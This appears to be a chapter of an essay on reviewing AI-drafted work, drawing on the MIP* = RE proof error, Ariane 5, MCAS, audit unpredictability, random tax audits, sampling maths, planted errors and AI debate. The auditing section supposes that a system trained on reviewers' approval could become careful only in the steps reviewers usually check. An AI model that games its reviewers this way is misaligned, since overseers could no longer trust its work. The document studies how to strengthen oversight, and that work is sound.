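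These reviews are fallible in the familiar ways, but they have much less to cover. A person can read a theorem, its definitions and a list of axioms much faster than they can follow the proof, and an expert's attention is now most useful there. The reader has to look at the axioms, though. Lean accepts the formal proof of Pham's theorem, which contains no holes marked "sorry", but the proof's one axiom is the bound whose published proof failed.

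## A lemma and a flight program: old steps that new work came to depend on

A proof checker can recheck an old proof, but only if someone decides it is worth rechecking. People tend to decide this once, when the work is new, and then build on it. A lemma in quantum computing and a piece of rocket software show how much harm an early decision to accept a step can do later. People, not AI systems, drafted both. Both cases are well known because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often reused steps cause trouble.

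### Questioning two provers

The lemma belongs to the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier with limited computing power checks whether a claim is true by questioning two provers, who have unlimited computing power but may lie. Fortnow (2020), in *MIP* = RE Redux*, compares the provers to crime suspects held in separate rooms. The verifier chooses questions at random and compares the answers. Thirty years earlier, Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown that a verifier can check exponentially long proofs this way without reading them.

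The provers may also share entangled quantum particles, which let them give correlated answers without communicating. MIP* is the class of problems for which a verifier can confirm a "yes" by questioning such provers. RE is the class of problems for which a computer program can confirm every "yes" in finite time, however long. It includes the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. In *MIP\* = RE* (2020), Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved that the two classes are the same. Their theorem also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a problem in pure mathematics from 1976.

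The proof relied on a *low-degree test*, which checks whether the provers are answering from a polynomial, a formula such as x²y + 3y. The arithmetic is finite: there are only q numbers, and they wrap around like the hours on a clock. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points. If d is 5 and q is 101, that is less than 5 per cent, so a prover can't easily pass off one polynomial as another. The test has three steps:

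1. The verifier picks a random point and asks the first prover for the polynomial's value there.
2. The verifier picks a random plane through that point and asks the second prover for the polynomial's formula on the plane.
3. The verifier accepts if the formula gives the first prover's value at the point.

Honest provers always pass. The first prover doesn't know which plane the second received, and the second doesn't know which point on the plane matters, so dishonest provers have trouble matching their answers. The test is *sound* if provers who nearly always pass must be answering from a low-degree polynomial. Raz and Safra proved in 1997 that the test is sound for ordinary provers. Entangled provers might have been able to cheat, so a new proof was needed for them. Thomas Vidick published one for three provers, and Anand Natarajan and Vidick later extended it to two.

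### An error in a central theorem

Vidick's proof uses induction on the number of variables, and each round adds a little error. If each of 1,000 rounds adds 0.2 per cent, the total is 200 per cent and the result is worthless. Vidick therefore ended each round with a step called Consolidation, which was supposed to bring the error back down to a fixed level.

*Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains what went wrong. Whenever the error exceeds the fixed level, Consolidation finds a part of the problem where the fit is especially bad and reapplies the theorem there to improve it. But these corrections require further corrections, each with a larger error, until the error is too large for the theorem to apply.

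Vidick (2020) describes in the blog post *It happens to everyone…but it's not fun* how long the error went unnoticed. Referees accepted the paper for a leading conference in 2013 and for a journal issue that appeared in 2016. Other researchers cited it 47 times, and Vidick guesses that at least half a dozen papers used its main result in an essential way. John Wright found the error a few weeks after he and four coauthors posted their theorem, MIP* = RE.

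This case counts against the simple thesis, much as Schwartz's factorization formula did. The error was in the proof of the paper's main theorem, which any referee would have recognised as important. But for the people who built on the theorem, its proof was among the steps that seemed unimportant to check. Vidick writes that the two-prover paper reused the flawed part "in a black-box manner", meaning that it used the result without going through the argument again. Vidick was an author of both papers, so knowing the argument well did not prevent the error from carrying over.

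The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a serious error in his own work. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, he says that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

Reuse also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, that rechecking it takes 40 hours and always catches an error, and that an undetected error would waste 200 hours of work on each paper that uses the proof. The expected loss for one such paper is 10 hours, so its authors have no reason to spend 40 on a recheck. For six papers the expected loss is 60 hours, so one recheck would save more time than it takes, but no single group of authors would gain by doing it.

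### What fell and what the repair saved

The error invalidated the proofs of five results that Ji and colleagues list, including MIP* = RE.

| Result | After the error |
|---|---|
| Simpler test, three provers (2012) | unaffected |
| Low-degree test, three provers (2016) | proof fails; weaker version recovered |
| Low-degree test, two provers (2018) | proof fails |
| Test for entangled particles (2018) | large-scale version recovered; small-scale version weaker |
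| NEEXP, a class with doubly exponential proofs, lies within MIP* (2019) | recovered |
| MIP* = RE (2020) | recovered |

To save the later results, the five authors replaced the low-degree test instead of repairing its proof. In the new test, the second prover receives a line along which only one variable changes, rather than a plane, so the test limits the exponent of each variable separately. For instance, x³y³ has a total degree of 6 but an individual degree of 3. The full version also includes diagonal lines and a check that both provers give the same value at the same point. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had used this kind of test decades earlier, and Vidick and Tsuyoshi Ito had shown in 2012 that its simplest case was sound against three entangled provers.

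The new proof does not need Consolidation because it allows the error to grow with the number of variables. This makes the test weaker. Suppose there are 100 variables and the limit is degree 5, but the provers use the polynomial x₁⁶. They can fail only when the line runs in the direction of x₁, which happens one time in a hundred, so they pass at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet with q = 101, no permitted polynomial matches their answers on more than 6 per cent of the points. The verifier can therefore trust the test only if the provers fail much less often than one time in a hundred.

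That is good enough for MIP* = RE, because the verifier there can use some extra communication, but not where the original claim was that very little was needed. Testing n pairs of entangled particles now takes some power of log n in communication, instead of a multiple of log n. For a million pairs, log n is about 20, and its square is 400.

Vidick withdrew the 2016 paper from the journal after six months of looking for another proof. The published *Erratum* attributes the failure to an induction step "not being carried out correctly". Vidick didn't know whether the original theorem was true, but had come to believe that the paper's techniques could not prove it.

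### Twenty-five gap notes

The replacement was itself a technical argument of about a hundred pages, and a great deal depended on it. In 2026, AI agents formalized it under human supervision (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*). The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean. Whenever the written proof and the formal version seemed to disagree, an agent filed a *gap note* giving the original claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and the consequences for later results. A person then decided what to do.

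There were 25 notes. Nine turned out to involve no discrepancy, 13 led to repairs in the formalization, and three led to corrected theorem statements. This count makes the paper look cleaner than it was, since several of the 13 repairs also dealt with slips in the printed proof. Here are five of the corrections, where m is the number of variables, d the degree and k a number that the user of the theorem can choose:

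| Place | Printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem, condition on k | k ≥ md | k ≥ 400md |
| Main theorem, boundary case | k = 0 allowed when d = 0 | k > 0 |
| Induction step for m = 1 | needs 4.04 ≤ 4 | sharper estimate gives 2.42 ≤ 4 |
| Error from joining the slices | proportional to 46km | proportional to 46k²m |
| Coefficient in the final assembly | 40 | 42 |

The theorem's error bound contains a factor of k², so it is zero when k is zero, a boundary case that is easy to overlook. For that case, the printed theorem implied that even provers who sometimes fail the test give perfectly consistent answers, which is impossible.

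None of the corrections changed the theorem's conclusion. A user who needs a larger k can choose one. The error from joining the slices had been understated by a factor of k. Its corrected value is 46k²m, and the other contribution is also 46k²m, so the total of 92k²m is still within the 100k²m that the next bound allowed.

The final bound has even more room. One of its terms is 100,000 × ε^(1/40,000), where ε is the chance that the provers fail the test. Even without the factors of k and m, this is below 1 only if ε is less than 10^(-200,000). Nobody would use such a bound for its numerical value. Later results depend on its general form, so changing a 40 to a 42 does no harm. But those small-scale results also needed consolidation to keep the error from growing with the number of variables at all, as it was supposed to do. A referee who had known how others would use the theorem could have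 skimmed the constants and spent the time on the induction.

Like the nine unreported errors that She and Wang found in statistics papers, these were mostly errors a hurried reader could miss without harm. Vidick has since used the library to complete a Lean proof of MIP* = RE itself, so the theorem no longer depends on trust in an earlier paper.

### Ariane 5: seven variables, four of them protected

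The proof of Vidick's theorem was faulty from the start, but the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Two identical inertial reference units measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby. Before lift-off, each had to align itself, which means working out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, the alignment program kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could resume it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board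 presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The program calculated a value called BH, or horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted BH from a format that can hold huge numbers into a 16-bit integer, where any value above 32,767 would cause an error. Code can guard against this, but the guard takes processing time. The engineers wanted to keep the computer's workload to 80 per cent of its capacity, so they had to choose which conversions to guard.

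They carefully analysed every operation that could raise an error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for BH. The board does not name the other two variables or report any trouble with them.

The engineers had seen the danger and decided to dismiss it, and partners at several contractual levels had agreed. The decision caused no failures on Ariane 4. But the board found that nobody had fully worked out what values BH could reach after lift-off, so the reasoning behind the decision was incomplete even for that rocket.

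Horizontal speed built up five times faster on Ariane 5. Suppose BH reached 8,000 on Ariane 4 (the real values are not in the board's report). The limit would be four times as high, which looks like a generous margin. If BH grows in proportion to speed, it would reach 40,000 on Ariane 5, well over the limit.

On 4 June 1996, the sequence ran as follows. The times count from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence.

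| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Both units enter flight mode, with the alignment program set to run for 50 seconds |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off, and the alignment results lose their purpose |
| 36.7 | BH exceeds the limit in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends out diagnostic data |
| just after | The main computer uses these data as flight data and swivels the nozzles to correct a deviation that never happened |
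| 39 | The rocket, at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment program would have stopped |

The program had about ten seconds left to run. The standby unit could not take over, because it ran the same software on the same data.

Several decisions besides the unprotected conversion contributed to the failure. The specification required an inertial reference unit to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults, which a back-up can handle. If the units had kept sending their best estimates, the rocket might have survived. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. In 1992, the project decided to replace the real units with simulated ones in its full-flight simulations, partly because it considered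 the units fully qualified already. The inquiry board accepted the technical arguments for this but found that including the real units could have exposed the failure. These decisions depended on one another, and a reviewer looking at any one of them could have found it reasonable.

The board noted that reviews in a programme of this size deal successfully with thousands of problems, and it didn't conclude that the reviews were generally poor. For two of the three unprotected variables, the judgement that they needed no protection held up after the change of rocket.

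### MCAS: the component itself changed

Ariane 5 reused old software on a new trajectory, whereas Boeing changed the software itself on the 737 MAX. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, after the original hazard assessment, Boeing let MCAS move the tail's control surface further. MCAS activated repeatedly on the flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019.

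The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation investigated how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. Boeing had not told the FAA the full scope of the changes to MCAS or their possible effects on safety, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew that the system's range had increased, but the FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned them. The certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training didn't know either, according to Courthouse News.

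A later report, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that limits in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to the report as quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

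MCAS is the clearest example here of a dangerous step that reviewers passed over because someone had judged it unimportant. But Boeing, the company under review, made that judgement, and the reviewers accepted it. Being better at telling which steps matter would have helped the FAA's engineers only if they had known what the revised MCAS could do.

### Recording the reason for skipping a step

The three cases have different triggers, so the same alarm would not have worked for all of them.

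| Case | Why people accepted the step | What changed | What could have reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree test | Referees had approved the proof | Larger results came to depend on it | A list of the results that use it |
| Ariane 5 | BH seemed to have a safe margin | Horizontal speed built up faster | A comparison of the new trajectory with a written limit |
| MCAS | The manufacturer did not call it significant | Its authority increased | A rule that more authority cancels the old assessment |

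A reviewer who skips a step could write down the reason, the facts behind that reason and the work that uses the step. When one of those facts changes, or someone wants to use the step elsewhere, the step goes back on the list for checking.

For the street-lamp estimate, the engineer could have written: "I have not checked the disposal fee. The project stays within £650,000 unless the fee exceeds about £47 per lamp." Working this out takes a minute. The estimate has £56,000 to spare, or about £50,900 before the 10 per cent allowance. Adding the £6,000 already included for disposal gives a limit of about £56,900 for 1,200 lamps. When the council cuts the budget to £600,000, the limit drops to about £9.50 per lamp, and the fee becomes worth a phone call to check. The county officer who wants to use £5 for 60,000 lamps would also see from the note that nobody had checked that figure.

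Ariane's engineers had reasons for leaving BH unprotected, but the board found no reference to those reasons in the source code. There was so much other documentation that the assumption was effectively hidden from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The board recommended that engineers give justification documents the same attention as code and identify all the implicit assumptions in both. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments, not just check that someone had carried out the verification.

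A written reason can still be a bad one. "Large margin of safety" would have looked fine in a comment next to BH, but "safe up to a horizontal speed of so many metres per second in the first 40 seconds" would have been much more useful, because someone could have compared it with the new trajectory. To write that, the engineers would have had to do the analysis that the board found missing, since a record can contain only the assumptions its author has noticed. The record also has to reach the right people. Some of the FAA's own staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that knowledge didn't reach everyone there who needed it.

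For the low-degree test, recording the reason for trusting the proof would have done little, because "two sets of referees accepted it" remained true the whole time the proof was wrong. But more came to depend on the theorem, so the useful trigger for a recheck would have been a new use, particularly one as important as MIP* = RE. Rechecking everything at each new use would defeat the purpose of having accepted results. A recheck makes more sense when the new result is much more valuable than the old one, or when nobody outside the original group has gone through the proof.

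Software can do part of this work. In Lean, if someone tightens a theorem's condition from k ≥ md to k ≥ 400md, any later proof that supplies only the old condition stops compiling. Lu and colleagues' project also marked every result that an open gap note affected, along with everything that depended on those results. In May 2026, the project rejected a change that would have removed the last visible hole in the main proof by adding two unproved assumptions to the theorem, so people could still see that the step was unfinished.

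Removing a step that no longer has a purpose takes less work than keeping a record. The Ariane board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment program immediately after lift-off, and more generally to run no software in flight that the flight doesn't need.

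## Financial auditing: a duty to test what looks unimportant

Written reasons for skipping a step contain only what the reviewer thought of. Financial auditors, like other reviewers, decide what to test by importance, but as a further safeguard, their professional standards also require them to test some things they would otherwise have skipped as unimportant.

### How auditors choose

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of *material* misstatements, roughly those that could change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts. A material figure is much like a reasoning step that the conclusion depends on. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold for materiality at about 5 per cent of profit, or £500,000 for a company with £10 million in profit.

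Auditors then concentrate on where a material misstatement is most likely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2301* requires auditors to obtain more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher, and to consider both the likelihood and the size of possible misstatements. The expected-loss table for the street lamps used the same two factors.

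Small errors can add up, however. The US risk standards in the Federal Register (2010) define detection risk as the risk that an auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that could be material "individually or in combination with other misstatements". Suppose 40 accounts, all too small to attract attention, are each wrong by £20,000. If the errors are independent and as likely to raise profit as to lower it, they mostly cancel and typically total around £126,000. If they all raise profit, they total £800,000, well over the limit. Errors with a common cause tend to go the same way, for instance when an AI system applies one wrong exchange rate to every account. Auditors therefore use a lower limit for individual accounts than for the accounts as a whole.

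A small misstatement can also be material because of its effect. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, Australian guidance that follows the international standard on fraud, mentions small misstatements that managers make to comply with the terms of a loan. The disposal fee for the lamps mattered in a similar way once the council had cut the budget to just above the estimate. Fraud by senior managers is ordinarily material whatever the amount, because it casts doubt on their integrity and therefore on other things they have told the auditor.

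### Testing what the auditor would have skipped

Under AS 2301, the auditor "should incorporate an element of unpredictability" in choosing procedures from year to year. In PCAOB standards, "should" means that auditors must comply unless they can show that they met the objective another way. The PCAOB's examples include testing accounts that "would not otherwise be tested based on their amount" or on the auditor's assessment of risk, and selecting items "that have lower amounts or are otherwise outside customary selection parameters". Auditors can also arrive unannounced or visit different locations each year.

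The international rule is similar. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the IAASB, which sets auditing standards for much of the world, states that the auditor "shall incorporate an element of unpredictability" when responding to the risk of fraud. The previous version already required this as one of the auditor's overall responses to fraud risk, and the revision gives it its own paragraph. The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The AUASB's examples include testing balances "that were not determined to be material" and lowering the threshold for investigating unusual figures.

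Auditors must run some tests no matter how low they rate the risk. The IAASB requires them to test bookkeeping entries for signs that managers have overridden the company's controls, because auditors can't predict how managers might do this.

These rules are mainly aimed at people who hide things. Employees who know which accounts the auditor usually tests can put a false entry somewhere else, and thefts by employees are often small. An unpredictable test can deter fraud even if it finds nothing. Most errors in AI-drafted work are not hidden on purpose, so deterrence matters less there. It would matter more if developers trained a system on reviewers' approval, because training could then favour careful work in the steps reviewers usually open and careless work in the rest.

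The rules have two weaknesses as a model for other reviewers. Neither standard sets a minimum amount of unpredictable testing, and the AUASB calls the extent a matter of professional judgement, so a single token test might satisfy them. An unpredictable choice also doesn't have to be random. An auditor who picks a small account on a hunch may surprise the company, but the result can't be used to estimate the error rate in the accounts nobody picked. Audit files are confidential, so it's also hard to find out how much these tests catch, and tax authorities provide better evidence.

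### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns to audit both by risk and at random. A formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF) scores returns for the likelihood of a significant change in tax, and the IRS audits those with high scores. The agency's National Research Program audits a random sample, drawn separately from groups of taxpayers with different incomes and tax credits. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the DIF formula.

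*Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, gives figures for individual returns that IRS field examiners audited. The last row is calculated from the report's counts of audits and staff time.

| | Random (NRP) | Risk-scored (DIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that changed nothing, 2014 | 11% | 14% |
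| Audits that changed nothing, 2016 | 13% | 12% |
| Average extra tax per return, 2016 | $6,882 | $33,771* |
| Returns audited per staff year, 2016 | 48 | 58* |

(*Includes a smaller group of returns selected for other reasons.)

Examiners changed a random return about as often as a high-scoring one, but the high-scoring returns yielded five times as much tax per return and about six times as much per staff year. The IRS's selection was good at finding large errors, though the scores would look useless if judged only by how often an examination ended in "no change". The returns the IRS would have passed over still contained plenty of small errors.

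The rates are similar partly because examiners looked more closely in the random audits. Random audits go through a return almost line by line, while the others concentrate on particular issues, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). A more thorough audit is more likely to find something small.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, removed this difference with a simulation. They used only returns from the random programme for 2006 to 2014. Every return had already received a full audit, so they knew what each selection rule would have found. A rule could pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They counted any adjustment below $200 as no change.

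| Selection | Tax found | No change | Average error in estimating underpaid tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted adjustments | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Same, with a tenth random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |

Auditors found more than three times as much tax in returns selected by a model as in returns selected at random, but nearly half of the randomly selected returns still had an adjustment of at least $200. These results give reviewers reason to concentrate on what looks important, but not to assume that the rest is free of errors.

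The last column shows why it helps to choose some returns at random. A model that always picks the returns it ranks worst gets little data on the rest, and its estimate for the whole population was off by 16.4 per cent on average. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced this error to 6.1 per cent. It also brought in about 5 per cent less tax, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

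In the weighted lottery, every return has some chance of selection, which the IRS knows, and returns with larger predicted adjustments have a better chance. If a selected return had a one in ten chance, its error counts ten times in the estimate, to represent similar returns that nobody audited. This makes the estimate right on average, but any single estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of 31 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model that always picks the worst returns. A reviewer of AI-drafted work could run the same kind of lottery, with better odds for the steps that seem important.

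Random audits can also be used to test new ways of selecting returns. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that machine-learning models had taken over part of the selection, but that the IRS had no process for checking whether they did better than the old methods. *Tax Gap* (2024), from Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the IRS was also piloting AI models to choose the NRP sample itself and had not finished documenting them. A sample chosen this way can still provide a fair test if every return keeps a known chance of selection. If the model can exclude some returns altogether, the sample can't reveal errors in those returns. The question has become more pressing as the IRS's listed uses of AI have grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025 (GAO 2026).

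Even line-by-line audits miss a lot of underreported tax. The IRS raises its estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to account for what examiners failed to detect. If this adjustment is right, the audits found only about 52 per cent of the missing tax. GAO criticised the IRS for not having analysed why so much goes undetected.

### Thirty random checks in a 200-step analysis

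Suppose an AI system drafts an analysis with 200 steps. A reviewer checks the 40 that seem most important, then checks 30 chosen at random from the other 160, and finds nothing wrong. How many of the 160 could still be faulty?

If one of them is faulty, the chance that it isn't among the 30 is 130/160. If there is a second, the chance that it has also escaped is 129/159, and so on:

Chance of finding nothing = 130/160 × 129/159 × 128/158 × …, with one factor for each faulty step

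| Faulty steps among the 160 | Chance that 30 random checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 13 | 6.0% |
| 14 | 4.7% |

If 14 or more of the 160 steps were faulty, a sample of 30 would contain no faulty steps less than 5 per cent of the time. The reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 13 of the 160, or about 8 per cent, are faulty. The true number may well be zero, but the reviewer can't show that with 30 checks. If one of the 30 had been faulty, the best estimate would be about five faulty steps in the 160, and the upper limit would rise to 22.

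There is a short cut for large remainders. If a share q of the steps is faulty, the chance that k random checks all come out clean is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k

This is the *rule of three*. For 30 clean checks it gives 10 per cent, or 16 steps. That is a little too high here because the reviewer knows that the sampled steps, almost a fifth of the remainder, are correct.

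The reviewer believes the 30 checked steps are correct, but some may not be. If each check catches only 60 per cent of errors, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, a clean sample is compatible with roughly two dozen faulty steps instead of 13, including some among those 30.

The limit also applies only to the number of faulty steps, not the harm they do. If a single error in the remaining 160 steps would overturn the conclusion, 30 random checks have only a 19 per cent chance of including it. The reviewer would have to check 152 steps for a 95 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find one particular error, such as an outdated lamp count.

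Sampling also can't reveal a step that is missing from the list. Auditors have the same problem with bookkeeping entries, and the IAASB requires them to get evidence that the set of entries is complete. Someone who samples an AI system's steps should likewise check that the list includes everything the conclusion depends on, preferably without relying on the system's own account of what it did.

If a sample wrongly suggests that an account is misstated, further work will ordinarily correct the mistake, as the PCAOB's *AS 2315* points out. But if the sample wrongly suggests that the account is free of misstatement, the auditor may do no further work. Similarly, a reviewer who finds something odd in a random step can look further, while one who finds nothing should still report the limit of 13.

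### How many clean drafts justify ending review

The same formula applies when a reviewer samples whole drafts to decide whether a system still needs checking. Lijo uses it to calculate how many drafts must pass a full audit without an error before the reviewer can stop checking. At the break-even error rate of 0.85 per cent from the earlier example, the answer is 352 drafts.

| Error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile | Clean audits needed |
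|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of clean audits needed to justify stopping rises with the stakes, because serious errors are worth checking for even when they are rare. If one error in a thousand drafts is too many, few reviewers will ever collect enough clean audits to stop.

Most good records are too short to show that errors are rare. The Berlin students who had seen 21 correct diagnoses in a row could rule out only error rates above 13 per cent. Lijo's drafter wrote 140 briefs without an error, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.1 per cent, well above the threshold of 0.85 per cent.

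If one of the 352 drafts is wrong, the reviewer needs about 560 audits in all, with no further errors. Restarting the count after each error doesn't work, because a drafter that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will eventually produce 352 correct drafts in a row. The audits also have to cover the same kind of work by the same system, because a new model version, a different prompt or a harder class of problem can change the error rate, and the old record is then only weak evidence.

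### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A clean sample may mean that the work is good or that the reviewer is bad at noticing errors. The PCAOB has a related rule for a company's internal controls, such as a second signature on payments. An auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude from this that the controls work, and has to test them directly. The equivalent test for a reviewer is to plant errors in the work and check whether the reviewer finds them.

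Suppose someone plants 20 errors in the 200-step analysis, and a reviewer who reads all of it catches 12 of them along with 9 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the estimate is:

Real errors = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors caught = 9 × 20 / 12 = 15

So about 6 real errors remain, though this estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. Catching 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 36 to 81 per cent, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors.

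The more serious risk is that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. If there are 30 real errors and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones, the reviewer finds 9 real errors. Applying the 60 per cent rate to those 9 gives an estimate of 6 remaining, when there are 21. This risk is realistic, since the AI reviewers of hardware designs discussed earlier missed about three times as many real bugs as artificial ones. One remedy is to plant recorded errors from the same system's earlier work.

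The result also depends on where the errors are planted. If they are all in the 40 important steps, the result applies only to those steps. If they are spread evenly, about 4 fall in the important steps and 16 in the rest, so a reviewer who opens only the 40 can catch only about 4. That low count is a fair measure of the whole review, including the steps nobody opened, if real errors are spread the same way. Whoever plants the errors must also keep a list and remove them all afterwards, or the test will leave new errors in the reasoning.

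### What random checks cost

In 2016, the IRS completed 3,843 more random audits of individuals than planned, partly because the sample was larger than expected, and 7,992 fewer audits of high-scoring and other ordinary returns. TIGTA estimated that this and other departures from the plan cost the IRS $262.5 million in tax it could have assessed. The IRS disputed the estimate, and some of its objections are reasonable, since the calculation assumes that additional audits would have been as productive as the average one. But random audits clearly displaced more lucrative ones.

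These audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) objects that they make "guinea pigs" of taxpayers, who may have to pay for professional help and spend a lot of time finding documents. The Advocate wants the government to compensate taxpayers if the audit changes nothing. Checking a random step in an AI-drafted analysis causes no such hardship and mainly takes the reviewer's time.

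That cost can still be high. Suppose 5 per cent of the steps in the analysis are wrong, a check catches 60 per cent of errors, and a missed error costs £10,000 in one of the 40 important steps but £500 in any other step. Checking one of the other steps at random then saves £15 on average (5 per cent × 60 per cent × £500). Having a second person recheck an important step saves £120 on average, if they catch 60 per cent of the errors the first person missed (5 per cent × 40 per cent × 60 per cent × £10,000). Using 30 checks on the other steps instead of on rechecks therefore adds £3,150 to expected losses. On these figures, the reviewer of a single analysis shouldn't check at random, and Koopman's rule for dividing time would give the same answer.

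But the £500 is a guess about steps that nobody has examined. If the true figure is £4,000, a random check is worth as much as a second look, and the expected loss from errors in the 160 steps is £32,000 per analysis instead of £4,000. The reviewer can't find this out by checking the important steps more carefully.

Random checks make more sense when there will be many similar analyses. Suppose a reviewer has time for 70 checks per analysis and makes 7 of them at random. If all 7 are clean in a single analysis, about a third of the remaining steps could still be wrong, so the checks are nearly useless. Ten analyses provide 70 random checks, and if all are clean, the upper limit on the share of wrong steps falls to 4.2 per cent. If 5 per cent of the steps are wrong, the checks will find about two errors on average, and someone can trace the consequences each would have had. The random checks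 cost £735 per analysis, and the result can benefit everyone who later uses the same selection rule.

The engineer with half an hour to check one street-lamp estimate should spend it all on the lamp count and the other figures most likely to change the decision. A county office that receives such an estimate every week has time to check one random line in each, and after a year it would know roughly how often the lines nobody reads are wrong.

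## Debate between AI systems: an opponent chooses the step to check

Reviewers check steps at random because they don't know where the errors are. Another AI system might be able to find them. In *debate*, one AI system defends an answer, and a second earns a reward for showing a human judge that the answer is wrong. The second system does this by pointing to a faulty step, so the judge doesn't have to guess which step to check.

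*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to train them on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

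### From a large claim to one small question

One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, an AI system claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. The opponent picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left.

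| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | True number | How the system splits its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is |

The judge then divides 15 by 3, and the opponent wins. If the system had put the false prime somewhere else, the count for at least one half would still have been wrong, because two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. For a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of counts and test one number.

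*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a pull request might go. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the calculation, and the opponent disputes one call to a software library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that a different version runs in production. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

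A human reviewer might well skip a version number, but the opponent will raise it if doing so would win the debate. The opponent can also raise something that none of the steps mention. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, one system recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time.

### What the complexity result shows and assumes

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can check the problems in NP. With a debate, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is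 finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

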